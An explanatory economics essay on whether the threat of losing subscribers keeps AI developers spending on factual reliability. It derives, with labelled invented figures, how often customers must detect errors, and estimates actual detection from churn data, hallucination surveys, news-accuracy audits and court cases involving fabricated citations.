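# Can reputation alone keep AI developers truthful when errors are rarely detected?

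## The claim that reputation keeps AI developers truthful

AI developers, the companies that train AI models and sell access to them, spend money to make their models' factual claims reliable, for example by cleaning training data and testing new versions on questions with known answers. Customers see very little of this work. The answers they get are usually fluent, and they often have no independent way to tell whether those answers are right.

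Economists have long studied markets in which the seller knows how much care went into a product and the buyer does not. One standard explanation for why these markets work is reputation: a careless seller eventually disappoints buyers, who then go elsewhere. For AI, the claim is that a developer whose model gives false answers will lose customers, so it will spend money on accuracy even if no law or inspector forces it to.

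The claim concerns truthfulness rather than honesty. A model is truthful to the extent that its statements are true, and honest to the extent that they match what it represents internally as true. A model that learned medicine from an outdated handbook may honestly give the wrong dose, while a model that shades its answers to please the user is dishonest even when the answer is correct. A wrong dose harms the patient whether or not the model is honest, and the wrong dose is what a customer might discover. Reputation therefore depends on factual reliability, the share of a model's factual claims that are true, which the developer can raise at a cost.

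### Who makes the claim and who denies it

The argument came up early in the debate over AI regulation. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, asked how to make AI companies accountable, the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center at Utah State University, answered that customers in a competitive market already hold them accountable "first and foremost". Its researchers made the case in Fox News' *Examples of how artificial intelligence tech can be used in fraud*. Washington Examiner's *AI controversy shows the market at work* applies the argument to accuracy, saying that developers do not need government oversight to make models more accurate because the market is already supplying solutions.

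The managers of Anthropic, a leading developer, seem to expect customers to act on reputation, which is part of the argument that reputation keeps developers truthful. In the October 2026 prospectus for its first public sale of shares, the company warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also depends on a small number of customers and distribution channels for much of its revenue, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, and told investors that losing even one big customer could hurt it. This is limited evidence, because companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus and a quarrel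 with the Pentagon has little to do with false answers.

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025) model the claim mathematically in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*. In their model, AI agents buy answers from generative models and resell them to users, and can privately pay to verify the answers first. Dealings stop when a hallucination (a confident false output) occurs, so an agent verifies to protect its future profits. Verification effort and prices both rise with the number of users who care strongly about accuracy, so the two economists expect more serious checking in law and medicine.

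De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They model an expert, such as a doctor or a lawyer, who pays for an AI system's recommendation and can check it at some cost before acting on it. The expert cannot see how much the AI firm invests in accuracy. They conclude that, under those conditions, only the prospect of paying damages gives the firm a reason to spend anything on accuracy.

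The two models rest on different assumptions about customers. Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that every hallucination ends the relationship, which implies that users notice every error and always leave. In the model of De Chiara and colleagues, the reputation at stake is the expert's, such as a surgeon's after a failed operation, and the AI firm has no returning customers to lose. Each conclusion follows from its model's assumption, and neither model shows how often real customers notice errors or what they do next.

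Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* compares AI developers to American meatpackers, who argued before the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 that their reputations gave them reason enough to be careful. Federal investigators went to the Chicago packinghouses and found otherwise. The example of army beef in the Spanish-American War is more relevant to AI than the general comparison. Soldiers could smell that something was wrong with their beef, but the army chose the supplier. Similarly, when an employer buys an AI subscription for its staff, the people who read the answers didn't choose the product.

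### Moral hazard and the returning customer

Economists use the term moral hazard for the temptation to cut quality when the buyer cannot see the cut. A builder who plasters over a wall without insulating it saves the price of the insulation, while the owner still pays the full bill. If they never deal with each other again, only conscience or the law deters the builder. A builder who hopes to do the owner's roof next year has another reason to insulate the wall, provided that the owner will notice the cold and know whom to blame.

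AI subscriptions seem to give developers a reason to protect their reputation, because customers decide every month whether to pay again. In an example with invented figures, a developer has 10 million subscribers who each read 100 answers a month. It earns a margin of 10 dollars per subscriber per month before spending on reliability, which costs 1 dollar per subscriber per month. Each answer makes one factual claim, which is false 2 percent of the time with that spending and 4 percent without it. The developer can skimp by keeping the dollar while customers believe it is still spending it.

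| Each month, while all subscribers stay | Developer pays for reliability | Developer skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability spending | $10 million | $0 |
| Profit | $90 million | $100 million |
| False answers in total | 20 million | 40 million |
| False answers per subscriber | 2 | 4 |

Skimping brings in an extra 10 million dollars at once. Any penalty comes later, as subscribers leave and stop paying. Economists call the profit a seller earns on a customer a rent, and in the example an honest developer earns a rent of 9 dollars per subscriber per month.

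The weight of those later losses depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a dollar of profit next month relative to a dollar this month. At a discount factor of 0.99, the 9 dollars due next month are worth 8.91 dollars today, the 9 dollars due the month after are worth 8.82, and the whole stream from next month onward is worth 9 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99), or 891 dollars. At 0.9, the same stream is worth only 81 dollars, and a dollar due in twelve months is worth 28 cents.

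Interest rates lower the discount factor a little. It can fall much further if a subscriber would probably have left for a cheaper rival anyway, or if the developer may run out of money before next year. The incentive to protect a reputation therefore differs between companies. According to *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), a paper on how providers bill for AI models, the market increasingly consists of small providers with less reputation to lose.

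If losing a subscriber costs a developer 891 dollars, or even 81, a small chance of that loss outweighs saving one dollar. A short formula gives the share of errors that customers must detect for the risk to outweigh the saving. Whether customers detect that many is harder to determine and depends on what they ask.

### What a customer can check

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before paying, and an experience good only after using it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. An AI subscriber has already paid for the month, so deciding to rely on an answer is the equivalent of making a purchase.

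Suppose a subscriber pastes in three plumbers' quotes and asks which is cheapest. He can check the answer by looking at the quotes, so it is a search good. He then asks when the pharmacy closes on Sunday, and learns that the answer was wrong when he walks there and finds the door locked. That answer is an experience good. If he asks whether a daily supplement will protect his heart, the answer is a credence good, because he may take the supplement for twenty years and never find out whether the answer was right. One man's heart attack, or the lack of one, is almost no evidence about the supplement.

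Reputation is least effective for credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot verify even after using them. A car's buyer, for example, cannot tell from driving it how much the engine pollutes. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* lists the car industry's falsified emissions data among cases where sellers exploited buyers' inability to verify quality. Carmakers' valuable brands and heavy regulation did not prevent the falsification.

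*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models how this affects competition between two AI firms. A more reliable model is worth an extra *v* to each user, but only a share *λ* of users can recognize the difference. All users notice that the reliable model is slower, which lowers its value to them by *ℓ*. On average, users therefore perceive the reliable model's advantage as *λv* − *ℓ*. Suppose, for illustration, that reliability is worth 5 dollars a month and slowness costs 1 dollar. If one user in ten can recognize reliability, the better model looks 50 cents worse than its rival on average. It looks better only if more than one user in five can recognize reliability. Zhang and colleagues find conditions under which both firms sell the unreliable model even though total welfare would be higher if one of them sold the reliable one.

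Their model has a single round of sales. They chose it over a model of reputation because, they argue, many users never get clear feedback, even after repeated use. They cite a 2022 experiment in which people still perceived algorithmic advice as a credence good after using it repeatedly. The choice is reasonable for the supplement question but poor for the question about the pharmacy's opening hours. Most subscribers ask both sorts of question, and a subscriber who finds that the model got the opening hours wrong may well trust its answers about heart health less. Reputation could then keep the developer truthful even on questions users can't check, so long as it can't cut back on accuracy for those questions alone.

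Customers may not need to judge answers themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal analysis of insurance for advanced AI, describes the everyday reliability of consumer AI products as fairly transparent, because hallucination benchmarks are widely available and reviewers document faults publicly. A buyer who cannot check an answer can still look up a benchmark score. It is unclear whether many buyers do, or whether the scores reflect the answers they get.

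### From spending to lost rent

Reputation disciplines a developer that cuts its spending only if the model then gives more false answers, customers detect some of them, some of those customers leave, and the developer loses the rent it earned from them. This sequence can fail even with an ordinary question about gardening.

In March a subscriber asks an AI model how to prune her hydrangea, and it tells her to cut the stems back hard. That works for some hydrangeas, but hers is a mophead, which flowers on the previous year's growth, so she loses that summer's flowers when she follows the advice.

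A developer that spends fully on reliability still gives false answers, 2 in every 100 in the example, so a single false answer does not reveal whether the developer skimped. The technology may also improve while a developer skimps. Rock, in *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, warns that AI products may get worse even as the technology gets better unless companies disclose more about them. Skimping is even harder to notice when better methods still reduce the developer's error rate, but by less than they would have otherwise. Customers cannot compare the answers they receive with the ones they would have received.

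An error is detected only if someone notices it and traces it to the model. A gardener who follows a model's wrong advice may do neither when her hydrangea fails to flower, because she can blame a late frost, which really can kill the buds. According to *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying AI hallucinations, the authoritative style of such outputs may also invite trust or shallow processing. Developers ask customers to do the checking. Anthropic's API terms, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Terms*, warn that outputs may be wrong even when their detail makes them look right, and tell users to confirm accuracy independently before relying on them. A gardener who looked up every answer in a book would detect many errors, but would have little use for the subscription. In some settings, someone else has a reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues mention the New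 York lawyer who cited fabricated precedents from ChatGPT, and in court the opposing side has every reason to look citations up, whereas no one has a similar reason to check the gardener's advice. The detection rates researchers have measured vary widely with the task.

Suppose a neighbor explains the mistake with the mopheads, and she remembers that the advice came from the model. She may still keep her subscription, because it also drafts her emails and helps her son with algebra, and she has no reason to think a rival would have known better. Losing one summer of flowers matters less to her than the trouble of switching. A hospital that traced a wrong dose to the model would have a stronger reason to leave, so the damage a detected error does to the developer depends heavily on who detects it.

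Even if a customer notices an error and leaves, the developer may lose little. If she moves to a rival that also skimps on precautions, some of that rival's disappointed customers are probably moving the other way, so neither company's total changes much. Or she may tell her friends that AI models make things up, and friends who might have subscribed to any developer then subscribe to none, so careful developers bear part of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that when an industry shares one reputation, firms are tempted to take fewer precautions because they benefit from their competitors' higher standards. Ortutay reports that Anthropic warned investors of this shared risk in its prospectus, saying that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and hurt Anthropic's business, even if its own models had caused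 no harm.

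## Calculating how often errors must be detected

To deter skimping, the risk of losing a subscriber must exceed a threshold that depends on the rent, the discount factor, the error rates and the number of answers each subscriber reads. Economists worked out the core of this calculation around 1980, with products such as hamburgers and appliance motors in mind.

### What a cheating seller gives up

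Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing repeat business makes a seller deliver the quality it promised, with no court or regulator to enforce the promise. Their model makes reputation a strong deterrent by assuming that buyers communicate freely, so a seller that cheats one customer loses all its customers in the next period.

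Even then, sellers cheat if the price only just covers the cost of good quality. Suppose competition pushed the margin in the running example down from 10 dollars to 1 dollar, exactly enough to pay for reliability. By skimping, the developer would gain a dollar per subscriber this month, and it would lose nothing when all the subscribers left, because its rent was already zero. Buyers who understand this won't pay extra for quality they can't check, so careful sellers have no customers.

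Klein and Leffler concluded that a seller keeps its promise only if it charges enough above cost that the extra profit from future sales is worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. They compared this premium to "protection money" that buyers pay the seller to perform. A price war between AI developers could therefore harm subscribers by removing the developers' reason to be careful.

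Only the costs a seller could still avoid matter here. Rasmusen and Perri (2001) put the argument into simple algebra in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, and point out that the price has to exceed each period's avoidable costs, but not an average that includes the cost of starting up. A developer that spent a billion dollars training a model may report a loss and still earn a rent on every subscriber, because the billion is gone whether or not it skimps. But if it has to train a new model every year to keep its subscribers, the costs of those future training runs are avoidable and reduce the rent.

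Klein and Leffler also considered a seller that expands its sales before buyers catch on. They calculated that, at an interest rate of 5 percent per period, a premium can still deter cheating unless the cheat increases its output by more than 20 times the normal level, which few manufacturers could do. Their example of a product for which the premium fails is money, which costs almost nothing to produce in any quantity. Serving an extra subscriber costs more than printing an extra banknote, but an AI developer can add subscribers much faster than a carmaker can add factories. A developer that had decided to skimp might first cut its prices or advertise heavily. The calculation below holds the number of subscribers fixed, so it somewhat overstates how well reputation deters skimping.

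### The size of the premium

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, calculated how large the premium must be. The working-paper version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, contains a short derivation. A seller that cuts quality and then leaves the market collects the price minus the low cost, once. A seller that keeps quality high collects the price minus the high cost in every period from now on. The two plans are equally profitable when

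premium = interest rate × saving from low quality.

A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of about 1 percent a month, and the saving in the running example is one dollar. The developer therefore needs a premium of about one cent per subscriber per month to stay careful, and it actually earns 9 dollars.

A one-cent premium is enough only because buyers always notice low quality after one period. Shapiro then allows for a chance that they fail to notice it, as they might with a product's safety features. The premium must rise in inverse proportion to the chance that buyers notice, so it doubles if they notice half the time and reaches about a dollar if they notice one time in a hundred. A rent of 9 dollars is enough if skimping for a month carries at least a 0.11 percent chance, or about one in 890, of losing the subscriber.

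In Shapiro's model, competitors don't undercut the premium because a new seller has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until buyers learn to trust it, and the later premium only makes up for that early loss. An established developer has already taken the loss, so only the future premium counts when it decides whether to skimp on quality.

In Shapiro's analysis, the chance of being caught is the chance that a month of skimping is detected. Customers of an AI model can't observe skimping directly. They see only false answers, which models from careful developers also give.

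### Adding false answers

Iyidogan and Ozkes build false answers into the condition. In their model of agents that resell AI answers, the threat of losing future rents is what makes an agent check. Put as a formula, an agent has no reason to skip verification if

*c*(*e*) ≤ *δ*[*h*(0) − *h*(*e*)]*V*.

Here *e* is the effort the agent puts into checking an answer, *c*(*e*) is the cost of that effort, *h*(*e*) is the chance that a hallucination still gets through, *δ* is the discount factor, and *V* is the value of continuing to deal with the customer. The left side is the agent's saving from not checking. The right side is the extra chance of a hallucination when the agent doesn't check, multiplied by its loss from a hallucination.

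The condition is easy to meet if, as they assume, every hallucination ends the relationship. Suppose a subscriber in the running example asks one question a month and leaves after any false answer. A careful developer loses one such subscriber in fifty each month, so each is worth 302 dollars to it. Skimping adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a false answer, so the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.02 × 302, or 5.98 dollars, which is well above the dollar saved. If only one false answer in a hundred drives the subscriber away, she stays longer and is worth 883 dollars. But the expected loss from skimping falls to 17 cents, which is less than the dollar saved, so the developer skimps.

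### Deriving the threshold

The condition therefore needs a loss rate *s*, the share of errors that lead a customer to leave the developer. It equals the detection rate times the response rate.

A subscriber reads *n* answers a month. If the developer spends *c* dollars per subscriber on reliability, a share *h* of those answers is false, so she receives *nh* false answers. Each drives her away with probability *s*, so her chance of leaving that month is about *nhs*. Spending less raises the error rate by *Δh* and her chance of leaving by about *nΔhs*.

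These chances are approximations, because a subscriber can leave only once however many errors she finds. The exact chance for a careful developer is 1 − (1 − *hs*)ⁿ. With 100 answers, 4 percent of them false, and a loss rate of 0.33 percent, the approximation gives 1.32 percent and the exact figure is 1.31 percent. At a loss rate of 10 percent, the approximation gives 40 percent and the exact figure is 33 percent, so the approximation is accurate only for low loss rates.

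Let *m* be the monthly margin before reliability spending. A careful developer earns *m* − *c* from a subscriber this month, and if she stays it is in the same position next month. Her value *V* therefore satisfies

*V* = (*m* − *c*) + *δ*(1 − *nhs*)*V*,

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = (*m* − *c*) / (1 − *δ* + *δnhs*).

A developer that skimps for one month saves *c*. In return it accepts an extra chance *nΔhs* of losing the subscriber, whose value it discounts by a month. Skimping doesn't pay if

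*c* ≤ *δnΔhsV*.

We only need to check whether a developer can gain by skimping for one month. If not, it can't gain by skimping for longer either, because it would face the same choice at the start of each month.

Substituting the expression for *V* and multiplying out gives

*c*(1 − *δ*) + *cδnhs* ≤ *δnΔhs*(*m* − *c*).

Moving the terms that contain *s* to one side produces the threshold:

*s* ≥ *c*(1 − *δ*) / (*δn*[*Δh*(*m* − *c*) − *hc*]).

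The formula holds only when the expression in square brackets is positive. Its first term grows with the extra errors and the rent from each lost subscriber. The term *hc* reduces the expression because a careful developer also loses subscribers to its own mistakes and so has less to protect. If careful developers never made mistakes, *h* would be zero and the formula would become Shapiro's condition for imperfectly observed quality.

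*Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts* (MacLeod, 2006) derives a condition of the same form for sellers who sometimes deliver a bad product despite their efforts. Klein and Leffler assume that a seller who provides the agreed quality never loses the customer, which MacLeod calls "an extreme assumption". This assumption would be plainly wrong for AI models, which all give some false answers.

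A loss rate above the threshold makes careful behavior possible but does not guarantee it. Rasmusen and Perri describe a pessimistic outcome in which buyers expect every seller to cheat and so buy from none of them. A seller that expects no repeat business has no reason to deliver quality, so the buyers' expectation is correct. Careful behavior would have been more profitable than cheating if buyers had trusted the sellers.

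### The running example

Suppose the margin is 10 dollars, reliability spending is 1 dollar, the error rate is 2 percent, and skimping adds another 2 percentage points. The expression in square brackets is then 0.02 × 9 − 0.02 × 1, or 0.16. For 100 answers a month and a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 0.01 / (0.99 × 100 × 0.16), or 0.063 percent. Reputation is therefore enough to deter skimping if at least one error in about 1,600 leads a subscriber to leave.

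The company's totals confirm this. A careful developer gives its 10 million subscribers 20 million false answers a month, and at a loss rate of 0.063 percent per false answer it loses about 12,600 subscribers. Skimping doubles the false answers, so the developer loses another 12,600. Each subscriber is worth 800 dollars at this loss rate, or 792 after discounting by a month, so the extra departures cost about 10 million dollars, which is also what skimping saves.

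The table shows how the threshold changes with the number of answers and the discount factor. The last column assumes a response rate of 10 percent, meaning that one in ten customers who detect an error leaves. This figure is also invented, and the real share would have to come from evidence.

| Answers per month | Discount factor | Required loss rate | Required detection rate if 10% respond |
|---|---|---|---|
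| 100 | 0.99 | 0.063% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.33% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 6.3% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 33% | Impossible (329%) |

In the bottom row, a third of all errors would have to lose the developer a subscriber. Even if customers noticed every error and traced it to the model, only a tenth would.

The number of answers matters so much because each one gives the customer another chance to catch a mistake. Klein and Leffler made a similar point about restaurant chains, whose customers can learn about quality from many visits to different branches. Someone who asks one factual question a month gets a false answer about once in four years from a careful developer and about once in two years from one that skimps. She could subscribe for most of a decade without being able to tell which kind of developer she was using.

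A developer with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 values a dollar due in a year at 54 cents today, compared with 89 cents at 0.99. The lower factor is reasonable even for a large company with access to cheap loans, because the developer must also allow for subscribers who leave for reasons unrelated to errors.

### Subscribers who would have left anyway

If a share *b* of subscribers leaves each month for unrelated reasons, the developer can't count on next month's rent from them, so *δ*(1 − *b*) replaces *δ* in the formula. When *δ* is 0.99 and *b* is 1 percent, the discount factor falls to 0.9801 and the threshold rises from 0.063 to 0.127 percent. The threshold doubles because losing 1 percent of subscribers a month nearly doubles the rate at which future rent loses value.

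Labor economists study the same problem in a model of wages that Acemoglu sets out in *Efficiency Wages* (2024). An employer can't directly see whether workers are shirking and catches shirkers only some of the time. Workers also leave for unrelated reasons at a fixed rate. The higher that rate, the higher the wage needed to make them work, because workers who expect to leave soon lose less by being fired. In the AI market, the developer corresponds to the worker and its customers to the employer.

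AI subscribers leave much faster than 1 percent a month. In an October 2026 study, Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao examined US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Nordqvist (2026) describes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. The data cover 174 million consumers, and the biggest providers keep fewer than half their subscribers for a year, according to Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*. The share still paying a year after their first payment is about 45 percent for OpenAI, 33 for xAI, 30 for Anthropic and 25 for Google, according to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026).

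Keeping 45 percent of customers over a year means losing an average of 6.4 percent a month, and keeping 25 percent means losing 10.9 percent. If all these departures were unrelated to errors, the threshold in the running example would be 0.50 percent at OpenAI's rate and 0.84 percent at Google's, or 8 and 13 times the threshold without churn. At a response rate of 10 percent, customers would have to detect 5 to 8.4 percent of errors.

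The average loss rate overstates the threshold for established subscribers. OpenAI loses 23 percent of new subscribers within a month and then about 4.8 percent a month, which lowers the threshold to 0.38 percent. Card records show when people stopped paying but not why. Some may have left because of false answers, and their departures belong in the loss rate, where they strengthen the developer's incentive to be truthful. Others left for different reasons. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users switching to it from rivals or renewing rose by about 25 percent that month. A developer that expects to lose subscribers at a rival's next release has less reason to protect its reputation with them now.

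The risk that the developer will fail has the same effect as churn. Klein and Leffler explain why a known closing date would be worse. In the final month the seller has no future sales to lose, so it cheats. Buyers expect this, so the seller has no reason to protect its reputation in the month before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An uncertain closing date avoids this, because the seller always has some chance of future sales.

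### When no detection rate is enough

Reputation can fail when margins are thin, even if customers are vigilant. At a margin of $1.50, a careful developer in the example earns a rent of 50 cents. The expression in square brackets becomes 0.02 × 0.50 − 0.02 × 1, which is negative, so no loss rate can satisfy the condition.

This happens because vigilant customers also leave a careful developer when it makes errors. A subscriber is worth no more than the rent she pays before she leaves, so a careful developer can't lose more than 50 cents per subscriber per month to its own errors, on average, however quickly its customers react. Skimping doubles the errors, so it costs the developer at most another 50 cents but saves it a dollar.

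In general no detection rate suffices when

(*m* − *c*) / *c* ≤ *h* / *Δh*.

The left side is the rent divided by the cost of reliability, and the right side is the number of errors a careful developer makes for each extra error that skimping causes. In the example the right side is 1, so the margin must exceed 2 dollars. The threshold rises steeply as the margin falls toward 2 dollars, from 0.51 percent at 3 dollars to 5.1 percent at 2.10 dollars.

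Klein and Leffler's remedy would be to charge more, but the card study suggests that this would be difficult for an AI developer. 凤凰网 gives a price elasticity of about −4.6, which means a 10 percent price rise would drive away about 46 percent of paying users. It adds that consumers increasingly see the leading services as close substitutes. In standard economic theory, a firm maximizing its current profit keeps a share of the price equal to one divided by the size of the elasticity. Here that is about 22 percent, or 4.35 dollars on a 20-dollar subscription. A rent of 4.35 dollars would put the threshold in the example at 0.15 percent, more than twice the original figure but still far from the limit. Developers that cut prices to gain market share would earn less than this and might come much closer to the limit.

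### How a wrong input misleads

The next table changes one input of the running example at a time, starting from 100 answers a month, a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.063 percent.

| Change | Required loss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 answers a month instead of 100 | 0.63% |
| Reliability costs $2 instead of $1 | 0.17% |
| Margin of $3 instead of $10 | 0.51% |
| Skimping adds 0.5 points of error instead of 2 | 0.40% |
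| 1% monthly churn | 0.13% |
| 6.4% monthly churn | 0.50% |

The detection threshold is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so with a tenth as many answers it is ten times as high. It is easy to overcount answers because usage figures include every message. A subscriber who has the model rewrite emails all day may read 100 answers a month, of which only ten contain a factual claim that could be wrong. Using 100 in the formula would make reputation seem ten times as effective as it is.

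The discount factor misleads in the same direction if it reflects only the interest rate. Churn of a few percent a month outweighs any ordinary interest rate, so an analyst needs good retention figures more than a precise cost of capital. Shapiro treats a long lag before buyers discover quality as equivalent to a higher interest rate, and churn increases the effect of the lag. If an error takes a year to come to light, more than half of OpenAI's new subscribers will have stopped paying before they could cancel because of it.

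Outsiders will find the number of extra errors hardest to estimate. The table's figure of 0.5 points also shows that some reliability spending prevents fewer errors per dollar than the rest, which the formula's average inputs can hide. Suppose the first 75 cents in the running example removes 1.9 points of error and the last 25 cents removes only 0.1. Cutting the whole dollar is profitable only at loss rates below 0.063 percent, but cutting just the last 25 cents is profitable up to 0.63 percent, ten times as high, because it saves a quarter of the money and causes only a twentieth of the extra errors. At loss rates between the two, the developer would keep most of its reliability program and quietly drop the least productive part. An analyst who used the average figures would wrongly conclude that it had no reason to cut anything.

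Developers may also be able to skimp by subject. If one answer in a hundred is about health, and one cent of each dollar spent on reliability pays for checking health answers, then cutting that cent causes a hundredth as many extra errors as cutting the whole dollar. Klein and Leffler argue that when buyers drop a firm's whole range after one bad purchase, the firm risks all its rents from them on each product. Similarly, when a subscriber cancels over a false health answer, the developer also loses the rent it earns from helping with her emails and her son's algebra. The threshold for health answers is therefore still about 0.063 percent, but it applies only to health errors, which are among the hardest for subscribers to detect.

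## Estimating how often AI errors are detected

The detection rate is the share of errors that someone notices multiplied by the share of noticed errors that someone traces to the model. If subscribers notice one false answer in ten and trace half of those to the model, the detection rate is 5 percent.

The effect of a detected error also depends on whether the person who finds it tells others. A subscriber can hurt the developer by canceling, without telling anyone. But a judge who finds an invented precedent in a brief has no subscription to cancel, so the discovery hurts the developer only if subscribers hear about it.

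### Noticing an error

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested whether people spot false answers. Researchers generated a true and a false answer to each question, so that participants couldn't identify the false one by its topic, and checked each false answer by hand against a reference answer to confirm that it was false. In the basic version of the experiment, each participant evaluated 18 answers, nine true and nine false, which appeared on the screen as if a chatbot were typing them.

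An experiment like this can't measure how often people notice errors in everyday use. Half of the answers were false, compared with 2 in 100 in the running example, and the participants were there to evaluate them, while a subscriber who asks for a recipe isn't looking for mistakes.

In another experiment, *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who saw web search results alongside a model's answers were better at spotting hallucinations. They also thought less of the system because they knew some of its answers were wrong. A developer that makes checking easier may therefore damage its reputation. The researchers caution that participants had no personal need for a correct answer, and that people who do need one may appreciate the chance to check.

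Few users seem to check AI answers without help. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure is self-reported, and those users may not open a link for every answer. If that quarter of users opened a source for one answer in ten, users would check only 2.5 percent of all answers.

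Survey data allow a rough estimate of how many AI errors people catch. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 percent of participants said they had experienced a hallucination, 18 percent said they had not, and 14 percent weren't sure, so 32 percent had never knowingly caught one. If only chance separated them from the rest, the number of errors each person caught would follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. When the average person catches *x* errors, the share of people who catch none is e⁻ˣ. Setting e⁻ˣ equal to 0.32 gives an *x* of 1.14, so the average participant would have caught a little more than one error in all their use of AI models.

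A subscriber in the running example receives 24 false answers a year. Someone who caught 1.14 of them in one year detected about 5 percent, while someone who took three years to catch that many detected 1.6 percent. These rates already include tracing the error to a model, because a person who reports a hallucination knows that it came from one.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Some people use AI models far more than others, which makes the true average higher than 1.14. But more than half of those who had experienced hallucinations said they recognized them mainly by poor quality, so they may have counted some clumsy answers that were true. They probably also missed false answers that were well written.

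Experts find many more errors than users report. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to news questions in 14 languages. Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 31 percent had a significant sourcing problem. One in five had major accuracy errors, such as invented or outdated details, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. This last figure is closest to the error rate in the formula, because an answer with a bad source can still be true.

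At that rate, someone who asks five news questions a month receives 12 seriously inaccurate answers a year. Even if the 1.14 errors that the average participant caught had all been about news and had come in one year, that person would have missed about nine in ten of these answers.

The assistants have improved. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compares the study with an earlier one by the BBC, which found significant issues in 51 percent of answers to questions about BBC news in February 2025. The later study found them in 37 percent. However, *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (Disrupts, 2026) reports that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested five leading models over ten weeks and found persistent failures on civic facts that change over time. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan,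 2026) describes three other audits, which found that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgment. Readers would find such failures even harder to notice than factual errors, and the calculation of factual errors leaves them out.

The share of people who use AI chatbots for news rose to 10 percent in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

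### Tracing an error to the model

A person who spots a mistake on the screen knows where it came from, but the source is harder to trace once someone has copied the answer into a document. Fabricated citations are useful evidence because anyone can look them up later, even if the person who used them didn't.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

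Every error in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database got past the lawyer or litigant who filed the document, so the database can't show how many errors lawyers caught before filing. With a few exceptions, it includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It therefore also misses fake precedents that no judge noticed.

AI-assisted filings must far outnumber the few hundred cases of AI errors identified worldwide each quarter. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. That share is uncertain because one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent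 in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The low number of identified cases could mean that lawyers catch nearly all the errors before filing, or that judges and opponents miss most of those that lawyers let through, and counting cases can't show which.

When courts notice AI errors, they blame the person who filed the document. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars in 2023 after they filed precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Another judge fined a lawyer 1,000 dollars, ordered him to take a three-hour course and wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

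In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited a case that didn't exist, and that two High Court judges had called the explanation "unsatisfactory". According to *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Someone who gets a false answer that way may never have chosen an AI product and has no AI subscription to cancel.

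A lawyer fined over an AI error usually knows which tool failed and can cancel the subscription, so the error counts as detected in the formula. Other lawyers often can't find out which tool it was, because many entries in Charlotin's database list it only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". When a court names the lawyer but not the model, the ruling does little damage to any particular developer.

Scientific papers provide better numbers because researchers can check whole archives of references, including those that nobody complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. That is 0.13 percent of all the references audited, but the share for 2025 must be higher because the audit also covered earlier papers.

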